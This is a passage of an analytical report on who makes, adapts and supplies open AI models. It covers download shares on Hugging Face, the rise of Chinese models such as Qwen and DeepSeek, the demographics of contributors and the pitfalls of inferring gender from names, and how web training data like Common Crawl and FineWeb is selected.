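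Lambert and Brand argue that these problems don't change the broad trends, since other data on use correlate strongly with downloads. This holds up fairly well for countries. Chinese models processed 72.7% of the tokens handled by OpenRouter's ten leading open models in January 2026. It holds less well for individual makers. DeepSeek and Xiaomi led on OpenRouter that month and Meta had no share, although its Llama models were second only to Qwen in total downloads.

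The people who publish the figures also have an interest in them. Hugging Face benefits from evidence that open models are popular and growing, and four of its staff helped write the most thorough study of its site. In September 2026 Nvidia announced that it was buying the company for $12.9 billion (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Says Hugging Face Will 'Remain an Open Platform'*). Nvidia publishes open models and sells the chips that most of them run on, so the owner of the main download record will also be a competitor in the rankings. Lambert and Brand's report grew out of a campaign for more American open models, and a wide Chinese lead helps their case. None of this shows that anyone distorted a number. Longpre and colleagues released their dataset, and Lambert and Brand released their list of models, so outsiders can check much of the work.

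### Repositories made by AI agents

A newer problem with counting uploads is that AI agents make some of them. Software that identifies itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories on Hugging Face in September 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the site's autumn report. That figure covers datasets and Spaces (small web applications) as well as models.

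The site gained about 2 million repositories in the first ten months of 2026. If September was an average month, agents created nearly 29,000 repositories that month. Only 6,500 of those were Spaces, up from about 3,000 in April, so most were probably models or datasets. Agents may have created more, because the count misses those that don't identify themselves.

An agent's upload may still reflect the decisions of a person who chose the base model and the training data and left only the work to the agent. But one person with a few agents can now publish hundreds of fine-tuned models, and a count of uploads would make that person look like many contributors. Counting accounts instead would correct for some of this, at least until agents commonly have their own accounts.

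## Which companies, countries and individuals supply the models

Until late 2022, most of the open models that people downloaded came from large American companies. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Longpre and colleagues, and the United States had more than 60%. Hobbyists and online groups then took a large part of that share, and in 2025 Chinese companies overtook the remaining American ones. In February 2026 people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models 153.6 million times, more than twice as often as the language models of the next eight major makers combined.

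### The American companies and Stable Diffusion

In 2021 the Herfindahl-Hirschman index was about 0.3 for makers and 0.6 for countries. (Longpre and colleagues list the two values in the opposite order, but the index for makers can't have reached 0.6 if the three American companies together had at most 60% of downloads.) An index of 0.6 for countries roughly corresponds to one country having three quarters of the market.

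Most of these early models were text encoders such as BERT, or image models such as OpenAI's CLIP, which matches pictures with descriptions. They could sort documents or search a photo library, but they could not generate answers to questions about abortion or the monarchy. The dominance of a few companies in those years therefore mattered less for the values models expressed than it would today.

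Then Stable Diffusion came out in August 2022, and thousands of people began to publish adapters for it. Companies' share of downloads fell by a third within about a year:

| Share of downloads (%) | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2 | 44.9 | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| Individual users | 16.5 | 34.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 |
| Online communities | 0.0 | 7.9 | 3.8 | 9.6 |
| Universities | 9.6 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 9.2 |
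| Nonprofits | 4.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 | 5.4 |

Three quarters of the companies' decline had happened by 2023, well before DeepSeek became famous. The figures cover only models that reached a weekly top 200, so the individuals in the table publish some of the most popular models on the site. When Longpre and colleagues credit each adapted model to its original maker, the share of downloads from makers outside the top 20 still rises, from 20% to more than half.

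*The AI Community Building the Future?* (Osborne, Ding and Kirk, 2024) examines Hugging Face when it had 348,181 models. More than 70% of the models had no downloads, and 1% accounted for 99% of all downloads. Although hobbyists were gaining downloads, a handful of companies had made the models widely used in the site's web applications.

The percentages have barely changed since, but nearly all downloads are now spread over roughly thirteen times as many models. In summer 2026, 99.2% of downloads went to 1.5% of models, or about 44,000, while 1% of the earlier total is about 3,500. The comparison is rough because the two counts may cover different lengths of time.

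### Copies of other people's models

Companies' share of downloads fell from 69% to 37%, while individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Many of these individuals publish copies of company models, so they are less independent of companies than these figures suggest.

In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community had the largest share of downloads of new models, at 16.4%, ahead of DeepSeek at 9.6% and Qwen at 4.6%. It converts other makers' models to run in LM Studio, a desktop program. The account comfy had 5.4% with files for the image-generation program ComfyUI, and mlx-community had 2.6% with conversions for Apple computers. Longpre and colleagues put the three accounts together at over 22%, and the shares in their table add up to 24.4%. Lmstudio-community alone makes up more than two thirds of the downloads they assign to international or online groups, so that category is less of a worldwide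 grassroots movement than its name suggests.

The ten most downloaded new models of that year are even more telling. Seven are re-uploads, conversions or components of older or better-known models:

- two copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which dates from 2022;
- a repackaged version of Alibaba's video generator Wan 2.1;
- a set of text encoders for the image generator Flux;
- small versions of Llama and Qwen, compressed to run in a browser or on a phone;
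- a conversion of OpenAI's CLIP.

The other three are DeepSeek's own releases. None of the ten is a model that an individual retrained to behave differently.

Some individuals' download totals come from tools. An account called Bingsu has 5.3% of all downloads since 2020, more than Meta's main account or OpenAI. Nearly all of those downloads come from two repositories. One holds small detectors that image software uses to find and touch up faces and hands, and the other, as its name indicates, is a mirror of someone else's object detector. Software probably fetches both automatically, and though these tools are useful, they don't express values.

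Nobody has published a figure for how much of the individuals' share consists of copies, but the methods used to make popular models give some idea. In 2025, compressed models accounted for 12.2% of downloads, up from almost none in 2022. Models made with fine-tuning methods that take little compute, such as adapters, accounted for 8.8%, and merges of several models for 1.3%. Adapters change what a model produces, though many of the popular ones only add a style to an image generator.

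Hugging Face found that individual users, taken together, were the fourth most common source of new trending models in 2025. But a model can trend for a week without many people using it afterwards.

### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, and other Chinese companies soon began releasing more open models. Baidu went from no releases on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each published eight to nine times as many as before.

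DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues report that concentration among models, makers and countries rose in 2025 after years of decline. It rose from a low level. The shares in their table imply a concentration index of about 0.05 for makers, equivalent to 20 equal suppliers, and lmstudio-community accounts for more than half of that index. Across all kinds of models, open AI was still much less concentrated than in 2021.

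Among language models, which are the ones that answer questions about politics and religion, concentration is far higher. Lambert and Brand show how quickly the lead has changed hands. They track the share of new derivatives built on each maker's models, leaving out mere format conversions:

| Maker | Early share | Peak | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 25% (November 2023) | 44% (August 2024) | 11% |
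| Alibaba (Qwen) | 1% (January 2024) | 69% (February 2026) | 69% |

The French company Mistral led before Meta, with 57% in December 2023. Chinese makers together had 70% of new derivatives in February 2026, so Alibaba accounts for almost all of China's lead on this measure.

The two big Chinese makers, Qwen and DeepSeek, serve different users. Qwen comes in many sizes and has 44% of downloads of language models with under 10 billion parameters, while DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of those with more than 250 billion. In February 2026, six small Qwen3 models had about as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral and three Chinese makers combined. But some of those downloads are automatic, and people who want a long conversation probably choose a larger model. Downloads may therefore understate DeepSeek's influence on what people read. Its V3 and R1 models produced up to 75.6%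 of the text that OpenRouter's leading open models generated in June 2025.

The 69% figure also covers only one month, the one in which Alibaba released Qwen3.5. Lambert and Brand describe Qwen's share from May 2025 to March 2026 as 40% or more and slowly growing.

Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, gives a count that isn't limited to leading language models. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives, Google 82,506 and Meta about 58,000. By the autumn, 凤凰网 reported more than 170,000 for Qwen. Over the first seven months of the year, people added between 180 and 210 Qwen derivatives a day, or roughly 40,000 in total. The site gained about 530,000 models in that time, so only about 8% of new uploads had Qwen as a recorded parent. Many of the others were probably image adapters, experiments or models whose uploader left the parent field blank. The 69% is good evidence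 that people who fine-tune a leading language model usually choose Qwen, but it doesn't show that most new models on the site descend from it.

### Chip companies as publishers

Two chip companies, Nvidia and AMD, published the most new models in the first seven months of 2026. Each created more than 200 repositories, far more than anyone else, according to 华尔街见闻's account of the summer report. Hugging Face says this is because a model tuned for a company's own chips shows customers how fast those chips are.

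AMD mostly uploaded converted versions of very large models and released no original base model with more than 100 billion parameters. Nvidia publishes conversions too, but it also trains its own Nemotron models, the largest of which has 561 billion parameters. Nemotron had 30.7 million downloads between August 2025 and March 2026, compared with 14.8 million for Ai2 and 8.6 million for IBM. Nvidia was the most downloaded of the newer American makers, but together they had about 56 million downloads, a small fraction of Qwen's total.

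Nvidia and AMD sell hardware, so they have good reason to publish everyone's models in a form that runs well on it, and little reason to care how those models answer questions about Taiwan. The number of repositories they publish is therefore a poor guide to how much they influence the models' values.

The summer report found that most of the American open models with more than 100 billion parameters released between January and July 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones. Some of their makers had fine-tuned a Chinese model, while others had compressed it, changed its format or fitted it to particular chips. Hardware companies uploaded so many conversions that they may account for a good part of these adaptations. The main original American models of that size were Nemotron 3, Trinity-Large from the startup Arcee AI, and Inkling from Thinking Machines Lab, a company founded by former OpenAI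 staff.

Chinese labs offered far more large models. In each of those seven months, the largest new Chinese open model had at least 754 billion parameters, and one had 2.78 trillion. In five of the months, the largest original American one had fewer than 130 billion. An American developer who wanted a very large open model usually had to start from a Chinese one, whatever they thought of its answers.

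### Europe, India and the rest of the world

For a few months around the start of 2024, European companies made the open language models that people most often built on. European models were the base for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 4% in February 2026. Mistral accounted for nearly all of the early lead, and its 7B and Mixtral models were the obvious choices until Meta released Llama 3.

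Cumulative downloads of European models more than doubled in the year after March 2025, from 65 million to 163 million, according to Lambert and Brand. But American downloads quadrupled over the same year and Chinese ones grew twelvefold, so Europe's share of the total for the three regions fell from 19% to 8%. Longpre and colleagues found a similar decline using a wider count, which includes image models and credits downloads to whoever uploaded the file. In their count, Britain, Germany and France have 12.1% of downloads since 2020 but 5.0% of the latest year's.

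Companies account for most downloads of models from the United States, China and Britain, while universities, nonprofits and volunteers play a larger part in Germany, France and most of the rest of Europe and Asia. As Europe's share of downloads falls and that of the two leading countries grows, companies may therefore account for more of the total.

India accounts for 0.9% of all downloads since 2020 but 3.4% of those in the latest year, just behind Britain's 3.6%. A single account may have supplied nearly all of each country's counted downloads in that year. India's share exactly matches that of strangerzonehf, which publishes mostly adapters for image generators, and Britain's exactly matches that of a publisher of Stable Diffusion. If these matches are not coincidences, strangerzonehf's downloads moved India several places up the ranking.

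South Korea is not among the eight countries listed with the largest shares of downloads. But its government chose five companies to build national models, and Hugging Face has since named it, along with France, among the countries competing with the two leaders in new trending models. This work may be too recent to show in the download data, which Longpre and colleagues collected only until August 2025.

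No African or Latin American country is on the list either. The smallest share on it is 0.2%, for Singapore and for Switzerland, so organisations based in Nigeria or Brazil supplied at most that much. People there may well publish under their own names, in which case their models count towards the 33.8% from unaffiliated users.

The near absence of these regions matters because makers tend to serve people near them. Hugging Face reports that models and datasets are typically used most in the region they come from, partly because developers look for models that represent their own languages. People in regions with few makers have to rely on models built for users elsewhere.

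### What a headquarters hides

Country shares are based on where each maker has its head office. Lambert and Brand call this "an imperfect proxy" because it doesn't capture the nationality of the people who do the work. A researcher in Paris or Bangalore who works for an American company adds to the American share. A small company can also count toward the country of its official address when most of its staff and customers are in another.

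A single label is least informative for collaborative projects. Osborne and colleagues report that more than 1,000 volunteers in over 70 countries worked on BLOOM, a large multilingual model from 2022. Even "international" leaves out nearly everything a reader would want to know about whose choices shaped BLOOM, and the same label could apply to a model made by two people in different countries.

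A maker's location also doesn't show where the users are. If a company in Ohio downloads Qwen, China's share in the public country table goes up, and the table has no record of Ohio. But the person reading the model's answers may be in Ohio, and someone else there may have retrained the model first.

The government of the country where a model's maker is headquartered has the most direct power over that maker. Officials who want a model to avoid a topic can press the company that trains it much more easily than they can press strangers who have copies. The location of the headquarters is therefore more informative about censorship than about contributors' personal values.

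### American companies and Chinese models

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairmen found that both startups and large companies were choosing these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their examples include Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. The chairmen call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want the government to keep such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to support American open models.

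The chairmen have a political case to make, but other evidence supports their account of why companies choose Chinese models. In a test on software engineering tasks reported by 凤凰网, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 solved 69% at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 70% at $13.41. In mid-2026 the bank UBS found that about 60% of companies had restricted their AI spending in some way, according to the Chinese financial journalist 龙 in *占比达41%！中国开源模型下载量超越美国*. One popular way to save money is to send the hardest tasks to an expensive model and the simple ones to a cheap model, often a Chinese one.

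How much a model's values matter depends on its task. A model that summarizes news or decides which customer reviews to hide has many more chances to favour one side of an argument than a model that sorts invoices, although its company may think of summarizing news and hiding reviews as simple tasks.

The same article reports that the six most popular models on OpenRouter were all Chinese, and one from Anthropic came seventh. OpenRouter attracts developers who shop around on price, so its ranking probably exaggerates the Chinese lead among companies in general. The article also reports that open models from all countries handled nearly a third of AI requests in June 2026 on Vercel, a platform for building websites and applications. Closed models still handled most of the requests there.

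Western companies released several open models in the autumn of 2026. Thinking Machines' Inkling-2-Mini got 6,921 likes in 13 days, the fastest start of any Western model on Hugging Face. Meta released Muse-Glimmer-30B under the permissive Apache licence, and it had 1.25 million downloads by the end of November, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had 2.44 million. In late October Mistral published the weights of Large 4, which has a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon released Ergo on 1 December and presents it as an American alternative to Chinese models, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

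These are respectable numbers, but Alibaba's are larger. Its Qwen3.8-27B, released in August, got more than 13,000 likes in its first month. An earlier Qwen model, about the same size as Meta's new one, had 2.1 million downloads within two weeks of its release in February. The Western models are too new for anyone to know whether developers will build on them, and that will affect whose values open models express more than the number of people who try them in the first month.

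### Downloads and control

Alibaba is now a major supplier of open language models, as Google once was of text encoders, but it does not control the copies people already have. People can retrain those copies, and if Alibaba decided that Qwen should give different answers, the existing copies would still give the old ones.

People who run Qwen as released, or a compressed copy of it, still get Alibaba's refusals and preferences. Alibaba's influence on values therefore depends on both its share of downloads and how much people use versions that someone else has retrained.

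Longpre and colleagues came closest to measuring what share of downloads goes to chat models retrained by outsiders. They traced how popular models descend from one another and found that models fine-tuned from earlier ones took 21% of downloads, and models made by further pretraining took 16%. Together these make up more than a third of downloads, but they include companies' fine-tuned versions of their own base models, and text encoders trained for one narrow task, such as telling angry reviews from happy ones. The share for outsiders' chat models must therefore be a good deal smaller.

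Derivatives can be evidence for either view. A critic can point to the 69% as a sign that most people who adapt leading language models depend on one company. A supporter can reply that each of those derivatives shows somebody using their freedom to change Qwen. But if the changes affect only coding style or the ability to write in Thai, Alibaba's values reach the derivative's users more or less intact.

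A model's maker also controls its future versions. Mozilla found that none of sixteen prominent releases came with its data recipe, so outsiders can alter those models but can't rebuild them with newer data. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, people could keep using and adapting the last version, but it would slowly fall behind. They could add knowledge by fine-tuning it, but few could afford to train a replacement.

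A maker that falls behind loses its position quickly. Meta's Llama models produced 37.4% of the text from OpenRouter's leading open models in January 2025 and none by August. DeepSeek took over much of Meta's share, but its own share fell from 75.6% to 31.1% in the seven months after June 2025. Changing models on OpenRouter takes little more than editing a line of code, so loyalty there is bound to be weak. Developers who fine-tune models switch more slowly because they have to repeat their work. Meta's models were still the basis for 11% of new derivatives in February 2026, six months after they dropped out of OpenRouter's leading models.

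This difference may also explain why the House chairmen expect removing Chinese models to take years, even though whole markets have changed suppliers in months. New projects can start from whichever model is best that week, while a bank that has tested and approved a model for customer service will keep it as long as it works. Today's leading maker has little influence over next year's projects, but its choices about what a model refuses may stay in use long after it has lost the lead.

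## Who the individual contributors are

A few companies train most of the base models, so if models are to express a wider range of values, much of that change has to come from the people who retrain them. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) counted 90,351 accounts behind the 505,277 language models active on Hugging Face at the end of 2025. Delangue estimates that far more people, a few million, already train, fine-tune or optimize models, but many of them may never publish the result.

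Hugging Face accounts contain little information about their owners. Profiles have no field for gender, and many people use a pseudonym, so researchers have to rely on names, photographs and linked profiles.

### Women in Hugging Face organisations

*Exploring the Role of Women in Hugging Face Organizations* (Tubella Salinas, González and Martínez-Fernández, 2025) started from the 1,000 most downloaded models, which came from 363 publishers. It excluded individuals and kept 192 organisations, which on Hugging Face are shared accounts whose members manage models together. These organisations had 14,988 members, of whom 12.06% were women. The gender of another 29.92% was unknown; excluding them, women made up 17.21%.

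No organisation had a majority of women, and 88 had no women. The few that were half women had four members or fewer.

The three organisations with the most downloaded models had no women. Across all 192 organisations, however, the share of women was almost unrelated to the downloads of an organisation's most popular model (rank correlation −0.03, where 0 means no relation and −1 or 1 a perfect one).

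The researchers also looked at who had changed the files of each organisation's top model. Men made 83.35% of the 5,274 commits, women 4.3%, bots 5.84% and people of unknown gender the rest. Women made about 5% of the commits by people of known gender, though they were 17% of the members of known gender. Commits and membership are both imperfect measures of who did the work. For example, women had contributed to the files of BERT and GPT-2, although the accounts that host those models had only male members.

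The team looked up by hand the 100 individuals whose models had the most downloads in December 2024. They found 60 men and 9 women, and could not determine the gender of the other 31. Women were 13% of those identified, close enough to 17% that the difference could be chance. Individuals have gained a large share of downloads since 2022, but this has probably not increased the share of women among publishers of popular models.

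### Guessing gender from a name

To label members of organisations by gender, the researchers gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro each person's name and, where available, location, and asked it to answer "Male", "Female" or "Unknown". They had first labelled 360 random users themselves, using photographs, social media and academic pages. Gemini's labels showed "moderate" agreement with theirs, as did those of two other models.

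The measure here is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

In this formula pₒ is the share of people on whom two sources agree, and pₑ is the share on whom they would agree by chance. "Moderate" usually means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60. If both sources used the three labels in the same proportions as Gemini did in the full study, pₑ would be 0.44, and a kappa of 0.5 would mean they agreed on about 72% of people. Some of the disagreements must involve people whom the researchers recognised from a photograph and Gemini left as unknown. Still, Tubella Salinas and colleagues conclude that the method can't reliably replace human judgement. They add, correctly, that men would outnumber women even if every unknown member were a woman, but women would then make up 42% rather than 12%.

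Gender is especially hard to infer from Chinese names written in Pinyin, the standard spelling in Latin letters. The meaning of the characters indicates gender, as *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research* (2024) explains, but Pinyin records only their sound. "Yan", for example, could be a character meaning "gorgeous" or one meaning "rock". Pipal, Wack and Vogel (2026), in *Who Gets Counted?*, cite a survey of 19,924 scholars in which the best gender-inference tool misgendered 43% of the Chinese women.

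Pipal and colleagues also tested language models on 10,000 Chinese given names in Pinyin, many of them chosen because they were ambiguous. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "Unknown" for 72% of the names and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 for 92%. Half of the names belonged mainly to women, and Gemini labelled 41% of those female. The totals imply that it labelled only about 9% of the mainly male names male. If the older Gemini model did the same on Hugging Face, the Chinese members it left out were mostly men, and the 17.21% figure is too high.

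Outright mistakes can also inflate the count of women, even though tools misgendered women 3.5 times as often as men in the survey of scholars. Suppose a group has 150 women and 850 men, and a tool gets 14% of the women and 4% of the men wrong. It counts 21 women as men and 34 men as women, so it reports 163 women. At that ratio of error rates, mistakes inflate the count whenever women are less than about 22% of the group.

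*Performance of name-to-gender inference*, a comparison of three such tools for medical researchers, found that leaving out uncertain names disproportionately excludes people from Asian countries. The 17.21% therefore describes mainly people whose names the model could classify confidently, on a site where Chinese makers now lead.

Pseudonyms could bias the count in the opposite direction, because women have a reason to use them. Terrell and colleagues found that project maintainers accepted women's proposed code changes more often than men's, but only when they couldn't tell that a woman had written them. A method that sorts people into two genders also cannot count non-binary people.

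### Other open projects and closed companies

The account of Terrell's result comes from *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Gender Diversity on Code Quality* (Cynthia and Roy, 2025). The study covered 228 AI projects on the code-hosting site GitHub that accompanied academic papers and had more than one contributor. Cynthia and Roy used software to guess contributors' gender from their names and locations. A manual check of 500 people found only seven errors, partly because the study kept only projects in which the software could identify at least 75% of contributors. The final count was 1,745 men and 196 women.

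Projects with at least one woman had a median of 42 forks (copies that other people make to work on), compared with 22 for the rest. They also contained more code, so the women may simply have joined larger projects. Almost none of the projects included a trained model, so the study is better evidence about AI researchers who write code than about people who publish models.

| Group | Women (%) | Who determined gender |
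|---|---|---|
| Members of 192 Hugging Face organisations | 17.2 | Language model |
| Top 100 individuals on Hugging Face | 13.0 | Researchers |
| Contributors to 228 academic AI projects | 10.1 | Software, partly checked by hand |
| GitHub's survey of open source, 2017 | 3 | Respondents |
| Stack Overflow's survey of developers, 2022 | 5.2 | Respondents |
| Google's technical hires, 2023 | 26.8 | Google |

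The first two rows leave out people of unknown gender. CIO Dive reported the GitHub figure, which comes from 5,500 responses. Tubella Salinas and colleagues cite the figures in the last two rows. The surveys are old, and their results depend on who chose to answer.

Of these figures, Google's is the closest to one for a closed AI lab, but the comparison is rough. The figure covers technical jobs across the whole company and counts only one year's hires, who may differ from the existing staff. Taken at face value, it suggests that people who publish open models are less gender-diverse than the people a large AI company recruits. The two groups also overlap. Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI all have accounts among the 15 organisations with the most downloaded models, so some contributors to open models are employees of large AI companies.

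### Age, education, pay and country

None of the counts above covers age, education, first language or pay. Ajibode and colleagues surveyed publishers of language models about how they choose, document and trace models. They found public email addresses for only 5,981 of the 90,351 accounts, sent 697 invitations and received 50 replies. Of the respondents, 54% called themselves researchers and 60% model integrators, with some choosing both. Only 6% had eight or more years of experience, so the field is young, though its members may not be. Professionals are probably more likely than the hobbyists who make image adapters to list an email address on a linked GitHub profile.

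Broader surveys don't specifically describe the people who publish open models. The Linux Foundation's *Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion in Open Source 2021 Key Survey Findings* (2021) has chapters on language and on access to education and jobs, but it invited anyone over 17 who uses or thinks about open-source software. It also ran a year before Stable Diffusion brought in many new model publishers. OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, asked its contributors about age and education, but they wrote and rated training data and did not necessarily publish models.

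British law requires large employers to disclose some pay figures, and Google's *UK Binary Gender Pay Gap Report* compares the average earnings of its male and female staff in the UK. No such law covers volunteers, and an account in a person's own name doesn't show whether an employer pays for the work.

The most serious omission is contributors' countries, because much of the argument for openness concerns people outside America and China. Longpre and colleagues chose not to locate individuals. Tubella Salinas and colleagues collected locations from linked GitHub accounts, but used them only to help guess gender. *Navigating Uncertainties* (2025) reports on interviews with 17 people who publish generative models, but all of them were in the United States or the European Union because of university ethics rules.

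### Resembling people and acting for them

Even if the contributors were as mixed as the world's population, their models wouldn't necessarily express the world's values. Political theorists distinguish between descriptive and substantive representation, a distinction that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* traces to Hanna Pitkin's 1967 book. Descriptive representation means that a representative looks like the people represented, or shares their interests or experiences. Substantive representation means acting on their behalf, and the test is whether the results serve them.

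Contributors can be diverse without their models serving diverse groups, and vice versa. A woman in Brazil who compresses Qwen to run on a laptop makes the contributors to open AI more diverse, but the compressed model still answers as Alibaba trained it to. A male engineer in Seattle who retrains a model under the direction of a disabled people's organisation may serve its members well even though he resembles few of them.

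Pitkin also discusses authorisation and accountability, and contributors to a model hub have very little of either. Nobody elects them, and a dissatisfied user can only stop using the model. The political scientist Jane Mansbridge describes an arrangement that suits a hub better, in which people pick a representative who already wants what they want and so needs little supervision. Users could choose models this way, provided they can find out what a contributor wants, which is hard when the contributor uses a pseudonym and leaves the description empty.

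Resemblance can still matter. Mansbridge (1999) argues in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?* that it improves substantive representation when a group mistrusts outsiders or when its interests are "uncrystallized", meaning its members have not yet formed settled positions. Shared experience then makes up for the lack of instructions from the group. This applies to many questions about chatbots. Few communities, for example, have agreed on how a chatbot should answer a teenager who has lost a parent, and someone who grew up in the community may notice a bad answer that no written rule would catch.

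### Whether identity changes judgements

The closest evidence on how identity affects contributions comes from people who rate text. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) had 641 Americans rate 15 posts and answer questions about their beliefs. For posts hostile to Black people, raters who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs saw less racism, with a correlation of −0.574. Those beliefs were associated with about 33% of the variation in ratings (the correlation squared), compared with 19% for political leaning and about 3% for gender. Women saw more racism than men, while Black and white raters did not differ significantly.

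In a second study, 173 people rated 571 posts. For the anti-Black posts, only raters' attitudes to race, free speech and the harm of hate speech were still associated with their ratings. Raters' beliefs are much more informative about their ratings than their identity is, though a group's make-up can affect its ratings indirectly because beliefs partly follow identity.

Later work suggests that the direct effect of identity is even smaller. *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (2023) analysed 13,036 ratings by 262 people of how offensive Reddit comments were. On a five-point scale, women's and men's ratings differed by only 0.02, while Black raters scored comments about 0.3 higher than white raters did.

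Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, reanalysed the same ratings along with three other datasets. They gave every rater a personal baseline, so that 50 ratings from one unusually strict person no longer counted as 50 separate pieces of evidence about a race or age group. With this change, no demographic characteristic had a detectable effect by itself in the Reddit data, but some combinations of rater and text did. For example, hateful words raised the scores of older raters more than those of younger ones. In an international dataset, the only characteristic that mattered by itself in both halves of the sample was a moral attitude, the importance people attach to protecting the vulnerable. The method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it may have removed some real differences.

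Demographics also do not help much in predicting one person's answers. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) is named after the mistake of inferring an individual's view from a group average. According to Maurer and colleagues' summary of the paper, adding raters' demographics to a prediction model did not convincingly improve its predictions.

This evidence weakens the inference from "mostly men" to "narrow values", but it doesn't show that contributors' values are broad. The studies looked at strangers paid to rate insults, whereas someone who fine-tunes a model chooses what to train it on and has far more room to act on a belief. People who publish AI models may also share an outlook regardless of gender or nationality, in which case recruiting more women from the same profession would change little. A survey of contributors' moral and political beliefs would be more informative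 than another count of names.

One experiment tested how raters' judgements affect the models trained on them. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of the same chatbot answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, then fine-tuned seven models on the ratings of one group at a time. Training on women's ratings produced answers about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than training on men's. Answers were slightly more emotionally aware after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and after training on white raters' ratings than on Black raters'. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, so the emotional awareness results partly depend on how that model classifies emotional awareness.

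The rule for combining ratings mattered more than the raters' gender. Toxicity fell by 24 points when Ali and colleagues trained on every individual rating, but by 16 when they kept only the majority rating for each answer. Averaging also leaves one rating per answer, yet it worked nearly as well as keeping them all, so the smaller reduction came from discarding the minority's view and not just from having less data. A developer who recruits a balanced group of raters and then takes a majority vote can still lose much of what the balance was supposed to add.

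## Who writes, filters and rates the training data

The people who publish open models supply only some of the judgements in them. Millions of others wrote the web pages that the models learn from, mostly without knowing their writing would be used this way. A few engineers chose which pages to keep, and volunteers, paid workers and other AI models wrote and rated the example answers.

### The archive behind most open text

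Common Crawl, the usual source of the web text, was for years nearly a one-person project. According to *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), Gil Elbaz left Google in 2007, worried that the company's data would make it a "monopoly of innovation", and founded Common Crawl the same year. He was still its only funder when OpenAI published GPT-3 in 2020. Common Crawl had one employee at the time and supplied more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens.

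No editor picks the pages. Since 2017 Common Crawl's software has ranked web domains by harmonic centrality:

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x)

Here d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from domain y to domain x, and the sum covers every other domain. Suppose 20 domains link directly to a local newspaper and another 300 lead to it in two steps. These domains add 20 + 300/2 = 170 to its score. The crawler is more likely to include a domain with a higher score, and it copies more of that domain's pages. Anyone who runs a website therefore influences the training data a little by linking to other sites, and the pages of a community that few websites link to are unlikely to be included.

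Common Crawl's staff say their archive covers only part of the internet. Facebook has long blocked their crawler, and the New York Times now does too. The crawler runs on computers in the United States, so multilingual websites tend to show it their English version. In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) report that English accounts for 18.5% of the world's speakers, 42.1% of Common Crawl's pages and, based on uploaders' labels, 57.4% of the data on Hugging Face by volume. The people who build datasets therefore seem to make the imbalance towards English worse.

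Small websites supply many of the usable pages despite their low rank. According to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026), the least-connected 99% of domains had 70.5% of usable pages in August 2026. The best-connected domains, such as WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, made up 0.001% of domains and had 2.7% of the pages. The least-connected group includes the sites of a Swedish rabbit breeder, a dog-walking service in Louisville and an Elks Lodge in Florida.

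Governments write some of the text as well. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) matches pages in FineWeb, a large English dataset made from Common Crawl, against a list of state media outlets. These outlets supplied 0.2% to 0.5% of the pages in each crawl, or several hundred thousand pages. In the crawls from 2014 and 2015, government-controlled outlets wrote about 31% to 45% of those pages, and editorially independent ones wrote most of the rest. By 2019 and early 2020, the controlled outlets' share was usually above 60%. Nobody at Common Crawl or Hugging Face chose this change, and it would be easy to miss without a list of outlets.

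### A language model as the judge of quality

Because the raw archive is full of menus, error messages and duplicates, developers train on filtered versions of it. A handful of organisations made the popular ones. Common Crawl lists Google (C4), Meta (CCNet), the French institute Inria with the Sorbonne (OSCAR), EleutherAI (Pile-CC), Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (RefinedWeb) and Hugging Face (FineWeb).

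FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, shows how one of these filters works. The full FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens from 96 crawls. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes how the team at Hugging Face selected from it:

1. They had Llama 3 70B, a chat model by Meta, score 460,000 random pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. They trained a small classifier to imitate 410,000 of those scores, and kept the other 50,000 to test it.
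3. They ran the classifier on all of FineWeb and kept every page with a rounded score of 3 or more.

The classifier is simple. An existing text encoder turns a page x into a list of numbers e(x), and the classifier computes

score = w · e(x) + b,

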